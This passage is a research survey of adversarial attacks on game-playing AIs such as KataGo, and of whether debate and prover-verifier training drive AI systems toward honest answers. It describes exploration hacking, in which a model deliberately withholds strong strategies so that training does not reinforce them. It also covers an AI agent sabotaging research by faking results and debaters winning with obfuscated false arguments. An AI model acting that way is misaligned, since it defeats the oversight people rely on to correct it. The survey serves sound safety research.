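The final victim was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 percent of games to the June 2022 network with 4,096 visits on each side. Some of this weakness may have arisen because the team switched off several of KataGo's usual self-play features to simplify the work.

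The ninth adversary then beat the final victim in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. All nine adversaries used rings and differed mainly in the group inside the ring, which was very large in round two, small in rounds four to six, involved in ko fights in rounds seven and eight, and a small diamond in round nine. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties. The victims did not learn this general defence, or at least did not apply it reliably to new variants.

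A real attacker might have access only to the finished program, so the team also took two adversaries that had never played the victims from earlier rounds and trained them against the final victim. One started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. The team calls it the atari adversary, after the Go term for stones with one liberty, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It gets the victim to build a ring containing bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap, with two empty points between them. If the opponent plays one of these points, the owner can play the other and stay connected, so the joint is normally strong. At the end of the attack, though, the connecting move fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have prevented this by capturing one of the adversary's many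 stones in atari.

The atari adversary won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The other new adversary, trained further from the original cyclic one, learned to pass on its first few turns before setting up a ring. It won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

### What attack and defence cost

The table below uses figures from Tseng and colleagues. Each adversary's compute includes that of any adversary it started from, and a dash means they give no exact figure.

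| Victim | Attack | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's V100-days | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring on the side | – | 47% | – | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Further-trained ring | – | 65% | 27% | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 1,865 | 6% |
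| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine-round victim | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Nine-round victim | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 1,401 | 5% |
| Nine-round victim | Passing first | 91% | 5% | – | 2,434 | 9% |

The shares for the nine-round victim slightly understate the attacker's relative compute, because the victim's total includes the compute of the adversaries it trained against. Without that compute, the ninth adversary's share would be 33 percent.

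Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In this procedure the defender needs the compute for both, because a victim can only train against an attack that someone has already found. The ninth attack alone took 1,005 V100-days, more than three times as much as all nine defences combined.

The exact ratio of attack days to defence days doesn't mean much. In round four the attack took 1,195 days and the defence took 8, but the team suspects that about 420 of the attack days were unnecessary. They had trained the adversary against an intermediate version of the victim, when starting against the finished victim with very little search would probably have worked. The team also ended some of the later attack rounds early to save compute, which lowered the ratio.

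Attacking the defended versions of KataGo does seem to take more training compute than attacking the undefended one, as Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project for general readers. But the difference depends on how much the victim searches. The fairest comparison is between the atari adversary and the original cyclic adversary, because both continued from the same early checkpoint but trained against different victims. After about 500 V100-days, the atari adversary was winning over 60 percent of its games at 256 visits, and it reached that level sooner than the original adversary had against undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary eventually won 97 percent of its games, while the atari adversary stopped improving at 4 percent. Nine rounds of training therefore gave no visible protection at low search but a lot at high search,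 at least against this adversary.

In KataGo's own run, attacks did not clearly require more training after the first fix. The best attack's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 65 to 75 percent across the three defended networks, while the extra training used for it fell from 1,155 V100-days to 1,098 and then 293. The team improved its training settings over the same period, so these figures don't show whether KataGo became easier or harder to exploit.

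### Slow convergence or none

On a pessimistic reading, training like this will never make a Go program robust, because there are too many variants to cover. Wu argues along these lines in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. The outcome of a race between two groups depends on how many liberties each has, which ones they share, the size of their eyes and whether there is a ko. The possible combinations multiply, sometimes across three or four groups, and a ring changes the way many of these factors work. Wu thinks people can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while networks need examples of a great many combinations and still fail on some of the rest.

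A more optimistic reading is that the supply of attacks is slowly shrinking. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network makes nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that earlier training had stopped other shapes from working. KataGo also learned to beat that adversary faster than the original one, which had taken it several hundred million training steps to beat. Both new adversaries trained against the nine-round victim stopped improving before they could beat it at high search.

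That last point is weaker than it looks, because an adversary's training can stall even when a better attack exists. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the victims they trained on, which could have suggested those victims were nearly robust. The ninth adversary later beat all of those victims, even at 4,096 visits. It also won 59 percent of its games against the final victim at the setting where the atari adversary won 4 percent.

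Nine rounds are also too few to tell the two readings apart. Suppose a program has N weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and each round removes one. If the cost of finding another is inversely proportional to the number left, then after nine rounds it has risen by a factor of

N / (N − 9).

After nine rounds, a program that started with 12 weaknesses would take four times as much effort to attack as it did at the start. One that started with 1,000 would take about 1 percent more, which is too small a change to detect. The program with 1,000 weaknesses would eventually become robust, but at this stage nobody could tell it apart from one that never will.

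A better experiment would be to train several new adversaries from random weights after every round, always with the same settings, and record how much compute each needs to win half its games at 4,096 visits. If training is slowly working, the compute needed should rise from round to round. If it stays flat over many rounds while the old attacks keep failing, the program is learning to stop individual attacks without getting much closer to robustness. Researchers could also keep some kinds of ring out of the training data and check whether the victim learns to handle them anyway. The nine existing rounds don't provide this test, because the team changed its settings and stopping rules between rounds and each adversary built on the one before.

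Even a rising figure would have a drawback, because the defender also has to find the next attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate attacks, or for training methods that learn more from each one. They also mention defences that keep updating the program while an attacker is probing it, so that the attacker no longer faces a fixed opponent.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

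Nobody seems to have published an attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. In May 2024 the project released the first of a series of larger, stronger networks, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed extra work to run it.

The networks have changed a lot since then. According to the KataGo project's website, outside contributors supplied two strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the project began switching its self-play to transformers in late August. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. The site has no results on ring positions. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which would probably not expose a weakness the networks share.

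The best available evidence is Wu's Go Magic interview, though he does not say which network he is describing. He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects KataGo to keep misjudging some configurations. This is consistent with the earlier tests, in which the May 2024 network had learned to handle the attacks in its training data but still lost most of its games to a larger ring.

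The switch to transformers may not help much by itself, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness. But their transformer never trained on ring positions, whereas KataGo's probably have, if the project still includes them in its self-play. Training an adversary against one of the new networks would test whether the two changes work better together than either did alone.

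## Exploiters in other games

Before KataGo, other strong programs had lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them. Researchers had exploited poker programs and simulated robots, and others have since tested training methods that should make agents harder to exploit. Researchers found weaknesses in most of the games where they looked for them, so Go does not seem unusual. But few agents as strong as KataGo have faced this kind of test.

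### Poker programs that did worse than folding

Around 2016, poker programs met in an annual competition that ranked them by their matches against each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead measured how much an opponent could win by studying one program's strategy. From that strategy and the bets so far, their method works out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. Suppose a program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets with 90 percent of its strong hands and 30 percent of its weak ones. After a bet, the probability that it has a strong hand is

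0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

The method, which Lisý and Bowling call local best response, then compares the available moves by looking a short way ahead and assuming that the program will call every later bet. Its winnings, like a trained adversary's, are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

All the poker programs tested, including the second- and third-best performers in the 2016 competition, were much more exploitable than a program that folds every hand, which loses 0.75 big blinds a hand. The programs that grouped similar hands together to make the game small enough to solve lost more than 3 big blinds a hand on average. Without this grouping, a program could consider only a few bet sizes, which the opponent could also exploit. These errors came from simplifying poker, so they probably have a different cause from KataGo's. But the competition results didn't reveal them, just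 as KataGo's rating didn't reveal its vulnerability to the cyclic attack.

### Learning the best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network trained by playing against the frozen victim, so the method works in other games too. They call the result an approximate best response. Each simulation in the search starts by drawing the victim's hidden cards, using probabilities calculated from its strategy as in the example above. The search uses that strategy to choose the victim's moves, and the network evaluates the position where the simulation stops. In games like Go, which have no hidden cards, the method closely resembles the search that Wang's team later used against KataGo.

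Timbers and colleagues first checked the method on Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, a game with only six cards. Both games are small enough for a computer to find the exact best response. In Leduc poker, the learned opponent recovered 86 percent of the true NashConv with a neural network and 99.6 percent with a table that stored a separate value for every situation. The results for Liar's Dice fell between these two figures.

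The results were more mixed in a larger poker game. Against a player who always calls, the learned opponent found 69 percent of the NashConv, while local best response found 99 percent because its assumption about later bets happened to be right. Against random play, the learned opponent found 99 percent and local best response 65 percent.

The team also trained a Leduc poker player with a standard learning algorithm, and it ended up slightly more exploitable than a player that acts at random. Against a nearly optimal opponent, it lost only about 30 percent as much as it would have lost to a best response. Results against the best available player can therefore greatly understate how exploitable a player is.

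For the larger tests, the team trained its own versions of AlphaZero. The chess version was weak, since its network without search could not beat the lowest level of the engine Stockfish. Even so, the adversary beat only an early checkpoint. The Go version was stronger, and its network without search won every game against two older Go programs. The adversary learned to beat the Go version at every search setting, but took longer when the Go version searched more.

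The Go exploit resembled the later pass attack on KataGo. Both relied on the same scoring of dead stones, but in the earlier exploit the adversary kept playing until the board was nearly full. The victim's network gave passing a value of 1, a certain win, but a low probability of being played, so the search examined it very late. In one case the search lowered the value to 0.23, but by then it had visited the move so often that the program passed anyway. Timbers and colleagues guess that the network had seen such boards only at the start of its training and later stopped evaluating them as losses.

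### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the kind of attack that some of them later used in Go. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In training, each robot faced randomly chosen old versions of its opponent as well as new ones. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many as the victims.

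In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. The adversary, playing the blocker, drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner loses to it 86 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent against a normal blocker. When the blocker's position was hidden from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of its games against the adversary, although it lost 78 percent against the normal blocker. So the adversary wins because the runner reacts badly to seeing it, and it doesn't need to get in the way. Behaving oddly isn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of games.

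In sumo, a robot that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. In 88 percent of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend a victim by training it further against its adversary. The victim learned to beat that adversary, but a second attack produced a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the victim. Years later, KataGo also learned to beat an adversary and then lost to a new one, despite having a tree search that these robots lack.

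### Putting exploiters into the training

Plain self-play never trains an opponent solely to exploit the current agent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that trains such opponents repeatedly. It keeps a pool of strategies, computes an equilibrium among them, trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock gains paper and then scissors. The equilibrium among all three is the optimal strategy, so the process stops there. In a large game, the pool may need a great many strategies, and each one takes a full training run.

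AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned in a league with a similar purpose. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, list the league's members as main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. Main exploiters train to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters look for weaknesses across the whole pool. The main agents then learn from playing both, which makes something like victim-play a routine part of training, but they learn to stop only the attacks that the exploiters find. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a strong new exploiter against the finished AlphaStar.

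*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested, on much simpler agents, whether training against a population of opponents makes an agent harder to exploit. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, and new adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them, although some agents were much harder to beat than others. When agents trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents, new adversaries generally took longer to succeed, and larger populations delayed them more.

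The delay required much more training, because each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent. A population of 80 therefore took 81 times as much training as a single agent. A self-play agent with that much extra training might also have been harder to exploit. In a second game, Simple Push, adversaries did no better against the population-trained agents than ordinary self-play opponents did, and training against two opponents gave as much protection as training against a larger group. The original attack in that game worked only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other symbols. The symbols had no direct effect on the game, but they gave the adversary another way to influence its victim.

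PSRO did badly in exploiter tests by Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*. They trained agents for six two-player video games with several methods, then trained new exploiters against each finished agent. In Pong, the exploiter won by 4.8 points against the best self-play agent and by 5.0 against the best PSRO agent. In Boxing, the margins were 69 and 85 points, respectively. One self-play agent had learned to hide in a corner of the ring, which stops working once an opponent learns to reach it there.

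The best results came from Nash-DQN, the team's own method, which estimates a table of payoffs for every pair of moves and computes an equilibrium of that table at each step. The exploiter trained against it lost by 1.7 points in Pong and by 75 in Boxing. These games are symmetric, so an exploiter could break even on average by copying its victim, and a 75-point loss means that the exploiter learned badly. The team trained some exploiters for five times as long, and Nash-DQN was still hard to exploit in most games. This is encouraging, but a better exploiter might do much better against it.

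### Strong agents known mainly from matches

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepNash learned the game by self-play with a snapshot penalty. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Stratego has about 10^535 possible game states and that DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DeepNash, quotes Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, who expected DeepNash to do very well at the World Championship.

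A newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, adds search during play and a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), training it cost only a few thousand dollars. Straka and colleagues describe its play as superhuman.

Straka and colleagues reached superhuman play in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player sees only the area around their own territory. Their agent trained only against its current self, with no league, old opponents or human games. It came first in ten weekly rankings in a row and won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever.

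The version they put online uses network parameters averaged over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Once training was well under way, this averaged version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the newest version. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains skills against opponents that the newest version no longer meets. This resembles fictitious play, where only the average strategy converges. But a network with averaged parameters does not play the average of the older networks' strategies, so Robinson's theorem does not guarantee convergence here.

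These results show that the agents are very strong, but not how exploitable they are. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a strong exploiter against DeepNash, Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent. The best human's 256 games against the Generals.io agent are some evidence that it has no obvious weakness, but people had used KataGo for years before anyone exploited it.

### Exact measurements in mid-sized games

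Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of weak exploiters by computing exact exploitability in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote fast programs to do this for five hidden-information games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. The games have about 6 to 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart).

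Across 7,000 training runs, the team compared methods based on fictitious play, PSRO and other equilibrium algorithms with ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make moves more likely when they turn out better than expected. The policy-gradient methods trained by self-play, with limits on how fast the strategy could change and a bonus for keeping it random. These simpler methods had the lowest exploitability overall. PSRO mostly did poorly, though some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in one game. DeepNash's method matched the simpler ones in a few cases but usually did worse.

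The result is surprising because PSRO and fictitious play have convergence guarantees that naive self-play lacks, but those guarantees don't cover runs of only 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only one version of PSRO, and they warn that longer training or other settings could change the ranking. At least at this scale, well-tuned self-play was a better use of limited computing power than building a population.

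Fan and Farina improved on these methods in 2026 by reducing the noise in estimates of how good each move is. In three mid-sized games, their agents' exact exploitability was more than 15 percent lower than that of tuned competitors. Their program for full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em also beat the established program Slumbot by about 0.03 big blinds a hand over a million hands. That game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so the result has the same limitation as the old poker competition.

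### Equal in matches, unequal against an exploiter

The clearest recent comparison is the agent in *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026), which plays competitive Pokémon's official doubles format. In this format, both players secretly choose actions for two creatures at a time. The agent won 59 percent of 150 best-of-three matches on a public ladder, so it is good but not superhuman.

Before each turn, the agent searches possible continuations and solves for an approximate equilibrium using counterfactual regret minimisation. This algorithm tracks how much better each option would have done, called its regret, and shifts towards options with high regret, so that the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Yu also built a version with the same neural network that searches with decoupled UCT. With this method, each side separately favours moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried, without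 computing an equilibrium.

The UCT version won 51.7 percent of 2,048 games against the solver version. It also won 85.5 percent of games against a simple fixed opponent, compared with 78.5 percent for the solver version. Yu then tested each version against a local best response that knew the agent's strategy and hidden information, but not which move it would randomly draw. The table gives the best response's win rate over 256 games against each version.

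| How the agent chooses its move | Solver version | UCT version |
|---|---|---|
| Always its favourite move | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| Partly at random, as on the ladder | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| At random, with the probabilities from its search | 49.6% | 83.6% |

The solver version is much harder to exploit than the other version when both choose moves at random with the probabilities from their searches. It loses this advantage if it always plays its most probable move, as both versions did in the matches Yu used to compare their strength. Computing an equilibrium strategy therefore gives little protection unless the agent randomises as the strategy requires.

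The 49.6 percent figure also leaves out weaknesses that come from the agent overrating positions. The best response chooses its moves using the agent's own estimates of the resulting positions, so it will not aim for one that the agent overrates. Yu reports that the agent's network is too optimistic early in the game and that neither more training nor deeper search fixed this. An adversary that learned from complete games, as KataGo's did, might exploit this optimism.

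### How the game and the search matter

In Go, an agent can lose only by misjudging positions, but in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, it can also lose by being predictable.

Search can help with both problems. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a program that plays games with and without hidden information. The program became less exploitable with more training and more search in Leduc poker and a small version of the board game Scotland Yard. The Pokémon results suggest that the kind of search also matters, since the UCT version remained exploitable with ten times as many iterations. But both kinds of search are affected by their network's errors, as KataGo's search was with rings.

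It is hard to say whether hidden-information agents are generally more or less exploitable than Go programs. The exact measurements come from games with at most about 27 million information states, which training can cover far better than it can cover Go positions. Low exploitability in those games is weak evidence of how well a network would evaluate unfamiliar positions in a game the size of Stratego.

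A full adversarial attack on one of the large agents would be better evidence, and it might not take much compute. Straka and colleagues trained the Generals.io agent in seven days on four graphics processors and released the training code. If an adversary needed 10 to 14 percent of its victim's compute, as the cyclic adversary did, the attack would take three or four days on a single processor.

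## The claim that debate and prover–verifier training reach honest play

If a debater is exploitable, false answers can win, so the case for debate and prover–verifier games depends on how close training gets to an equilibrium:

1. In equilibrium, the players give correct answers.
2. Training brings the players to an approximate equilibrium.
3. So the trained system gives correct answers most of the time.

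*AI safety via debate* presents the first two steps as things to hope for if lying is harder than refuting a lie. It adds that training must be stable near the equilibrium. Otherwise the debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest argument. Researchers have since proved a good deal about what happens in equilibrium, but much less about whether training reaches it.

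### Debate with unlimited and limited computing power

The theorem in *AI safety via debate* replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Many of these problems seem far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

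Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must also give a count for each half, and she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second count should be two, so he challenges it. Alice splits that range again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second count. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can easily check. Each split halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to a billion takes only about 30 rounds.

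The debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power, and Bob needs a lot of it to know the right count for every range. The theorem also assumes that both debaters play optimally, which is a Nash equilibrium. It gives no guarantee for debaters who are only close to equilibrium.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* assumes a more realistic limit on the honest debater's computing power. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. One debater writes out all the steps, the other points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs about T log T steps, little more than the task itself, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Human judges answer the same number of questions however long the task is. If people's judgements vary, the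 honest debater still wins at least 60 percent of the time, provided that small changes in those judgements don't affect the result much.

These theorems describe a winning strategy, not an equilibrium, but they imply that the verdict is correct in every equilibrium if judgements don't vary. This is because no player in a zero-sum game gets less in equilibrium than it can guarantee itself. However, the debater on the wrong side loses whatever it says, so it has no incentive to be truthful. This falls short of the hope in *AI safety via debate* that both debaters would try to tell the truth, but a correct verdict is what matters for oversight.

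The drawback is that a debater must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check in full if they had the time. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part of the code works.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts and debating only one of them, as in the prime-counting example. But then an honest debater with limited computing power can lose.

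Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. To challenge the right range, Bob would have to find a factor, and there is no known efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. Both debaters know that one of Alice's claims is false, but neither can tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments came up naturally in earlier experiments.

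In their version of debate, Alice (the prover) still splits her claim into parts, but Bob (the estimator) doesn't have to find the false one. He gives probabilities for the parts being true, and Alice has to pick a part where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Suppose Alice bets that one of these figures is too low and a human then checks that part. Her average gain is

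0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Bob can also say that exactly one part is false, which fits the low probability he gave her original claim.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability p of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · p, for some moderate ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to wipe out the majority, and in the worst case the errors always occur together, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 20 essential steps, a single error can overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 20. Alice may therefore lose with a correct proof, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because instability makes the method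 less useful but doesn't help a dishonest Alice.

The theorem took its present form in July 2026. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in an earlier version that was caused by its definition of stability.

### How close is close enough?

The theorem about prover–estimator debate uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) plays a best response to it. Alice leads, so her strategy has to do about as well as possible against an opponent who knows it. This is close to requiring low exploitability.

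The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round, so that when one of Bob's lies is exposed, Alice wins back more than she lost from it. The reward for the right answer at the start is therefore small. If Alice's argument has d levels of splitting, that reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), compared with stakes of 1 in the final round.

Suppose Alice answers a share γ of the questions wrongly. A good Bob can then hold her average payoff to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η gets smaller as Bob computes more. By being honest, she could get at least (1 − 2δ)/ρ^(d+1), where δ allows for questions on which she has no suitable argument. If neither player can gain more than ε by switching, honesty can beat her current strategy by only so much, and working this through gives

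γ ≤ 2δ + (η + 2ε) · ρ^(d+1).

The error rate therefore depends on how close training gets to equilibrium, and the bound multiplies ε by a number that grows exponentially with depth. If ρ = 4 and d = 5, ρ^(d+1) is 4,096. To guarantee an error rate below 5 percent, the theorem then requires an ε below about 0.0000024, in a game where a debater can win or lose about one point. At an ε of about 0.00012, the bound reaches 100 percent and guarantees nothing. The true error rate could be much lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

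Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded, since dishonesty should lower it. This works only if Bob is close to a best response, because a dishonest Alice can also earn a high payoff against a Bob that can't counter her. They therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### Equilibria of prover–verifier games

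Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the prover–verifier game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the question. They set no particular limit on either player's computing power, but they assume the verifier can follow some complete and sound rule.

The outcome depends heavily on the order of play. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can commit to the right answer and never learn to check anything. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to use any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If they choose at the same time and see the question afterwards, every complete and sound way of checking is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless outcomes. For example, if the verifier ignores the prover, neither gains by changing strategy alone.

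The equilibria match the complete and sound protocols exactly only when the verifier commits to its rule first, before anyone sees the question. That rule then has to hold up against the best available prover. In prover–estimator debate, by contrast, the prover has to hold up against the estimator. At equilibrium in Anil and colleagues' game, the prover still offers false evidence when the correct answer is "no", but the verifier rejects it.

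Kirchner and colleagues also make the verifier the leader, but require it to resist only sneaky provers from the same family of models as the helpful prover. This requirement is easier to meet, and it may be enough if people only use solutions from that family. But it is hard to know whether training has found the most deceptive prover in the family.

For one very small game, Anil and colleagues also prove that training reaches the right equilibrium. The prover sees a single bit and always wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send the message "1" only when the bit is 1, but it can always send a blank message. Under gradient descent, the verifier learns to answer 1 only when it receives "1", as long as the prover starts with some chance of sending each permitted message. There is no such proof for larger games, and Anil and colleagues warn that systems deployed before they reach equilibrium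 could behave unexpectedly.

### The case that training gets there

The UK AI Security Institute has made the most detailed attempt to argue that debate training would reach an equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In its scenario, a slightly superhuman AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent by debate to prevent this. The paper presents its argument as a sketch that future research would have to complete.

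The first claim is that an efficient equilibrium exists, meaning one in which Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. The theorem on prover–estimator debate now proves this under its assumptions, but it shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by correcting his probabilities whenever Alice can distinguish them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The bound on Bob's size also grows with 1/η², which is more than 100 billion in the example above, and exponentially with the number of parts in each split. A much smaller Bob might be enough, but the theorem doesn't show this.

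Buhl and colleagues next need evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes to either model bring no gain. They propose checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the answers look reasonable. These checks provide modest evidence even for a local equilibrium, and self-play can stop improving while a large gain is still available through a strategy that training no longer explores.

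The hardest claim to support is that this local equilibrium is also approximately global, so that no very different strategy would do much better. As evidence that training can find such an equilibrium in a reasonable time, Buhl and colleagues cite a result that algorithms can quickly find the equilibria of tabular leader–follower games, which are small enough to list every situation in a table. They call this evidence weak because debate between language models is not tabular. They also worry that a model may know something from experience that takes an enormous argument to justify step by step.

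Even if training could find the right equilibrium, it might settle somewhere else. The authors admit they have no good evidence that it won't get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse but a large one would help. They are less worried that a model will use knowledge of how the updates work to manipulate its own training, because they assume the system is only slightly superhuman.

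They consider exploration hacking the main danger, although they describe this as mostly a hunch. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training won't reinforce it. For example, Bob might hold back a strong counterargument to keep people from knowing about it. Training then never rewards the argument, and the debate appears to have settled even though Bob could do better.

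To rule this out, a developer would need exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards. Nobody knows how to get these reliably. One idea is to train a separate model to predict how much more reward exploration would bring. Another is to freeze Alice and train Bob further, which is essentially victim-play. If Alice's reward falls sharply, she was exploitable. If it doesn't, that is some reassurance, but Bob may have failed to find the right attack or may still be holding back.

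Despite these gaps, Buhl and colleagues expect models to approach equilibrium with enough training, because training rewards good play. That is a reasonable starting point, but the known guarantees for self-play hold only under conditions that large training runs don't meet. Buhl and colleagues also say their argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### Learning against an unknown judge

More recent work suggests that training is harder than the equilibrium theorems make it look. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that debate theory has mostly ignored whether debaters can learn a winning strategy, which can exist without their ever finding it. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule at first. They see only the verdict after each debate and never learn whether it led to the right answer.

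One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. If the first debater uses the good argument, the judge gives the correct answer. If it uses the bad one, the judge gives whatever answer the second debater names. Suppose the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and the second names the same wrong answer. The judge then gives that answer, so the first debater wins, has no incentive to change, and repeats the wrong answer in every later round.

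The second debater has blundered, but by a worst-case standard its strategy is as good as any other, because every strategy loses to an opponent with the good argument. In this example, debaters who minimise their worst-case losses can give wrong answers in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. If the second debater instead minimises its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, it always challenges the first debater's answer, and the expected number of wrong answers over the whole run is at most 1.5.

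Changing the objective doesn't always help. In another example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest studying cooperative training. It is unclear how this would work with models people don't trust, because the cooperating debaters must already be aiming for the right answer. The examples are also artificial, so they show that debate training can fail in these ways but not how often it would.

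Another option is to remove the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents efficient protocols in which a single prover convinces a verifier about computations that rely on human judgement. Training would no longer have to bring two debaters to an equilibrium, but a model would still have to learn the honest strategy.

### Why the safety case has to tolerate errors

Even in an approximate equilibrium, debate gives correct answers only if winning arguments are usually true. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and asks a simulated human judge about each. This process would take far too much computation to run, but they hope that it is usually right and that debate gives nearly the same answers. However, the process might miss truths that people know from experience and can't easily argue for. It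 could also accept an argument that uses a word in different senses in different branches, since the judge never compares the branches. And people may share biases that debaters learn to exploit.

The authors expect random mistakes by judges to average out over training and worry mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues give an example where random mistakes don't average out. When an average of k randomly chosen verdicts are wrong, even cooperating debaters give at least 1.5k wrong answers on average. Every question in that example has the same right answer, but the pair of arguments that misleads the judge varies arbitrarily from question to question. Real training might do better if judges' weaknesses follow patterns that debaters can learn.

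Buhl and colleagues hope to prove at most that the agent is wrong in no more than a small share of cases. That limit doesn't show which answers are wrong, so the errors could all fall where they do the most harm. They therefore assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and restrict the argument to settings where serious damage requires many bad actions.

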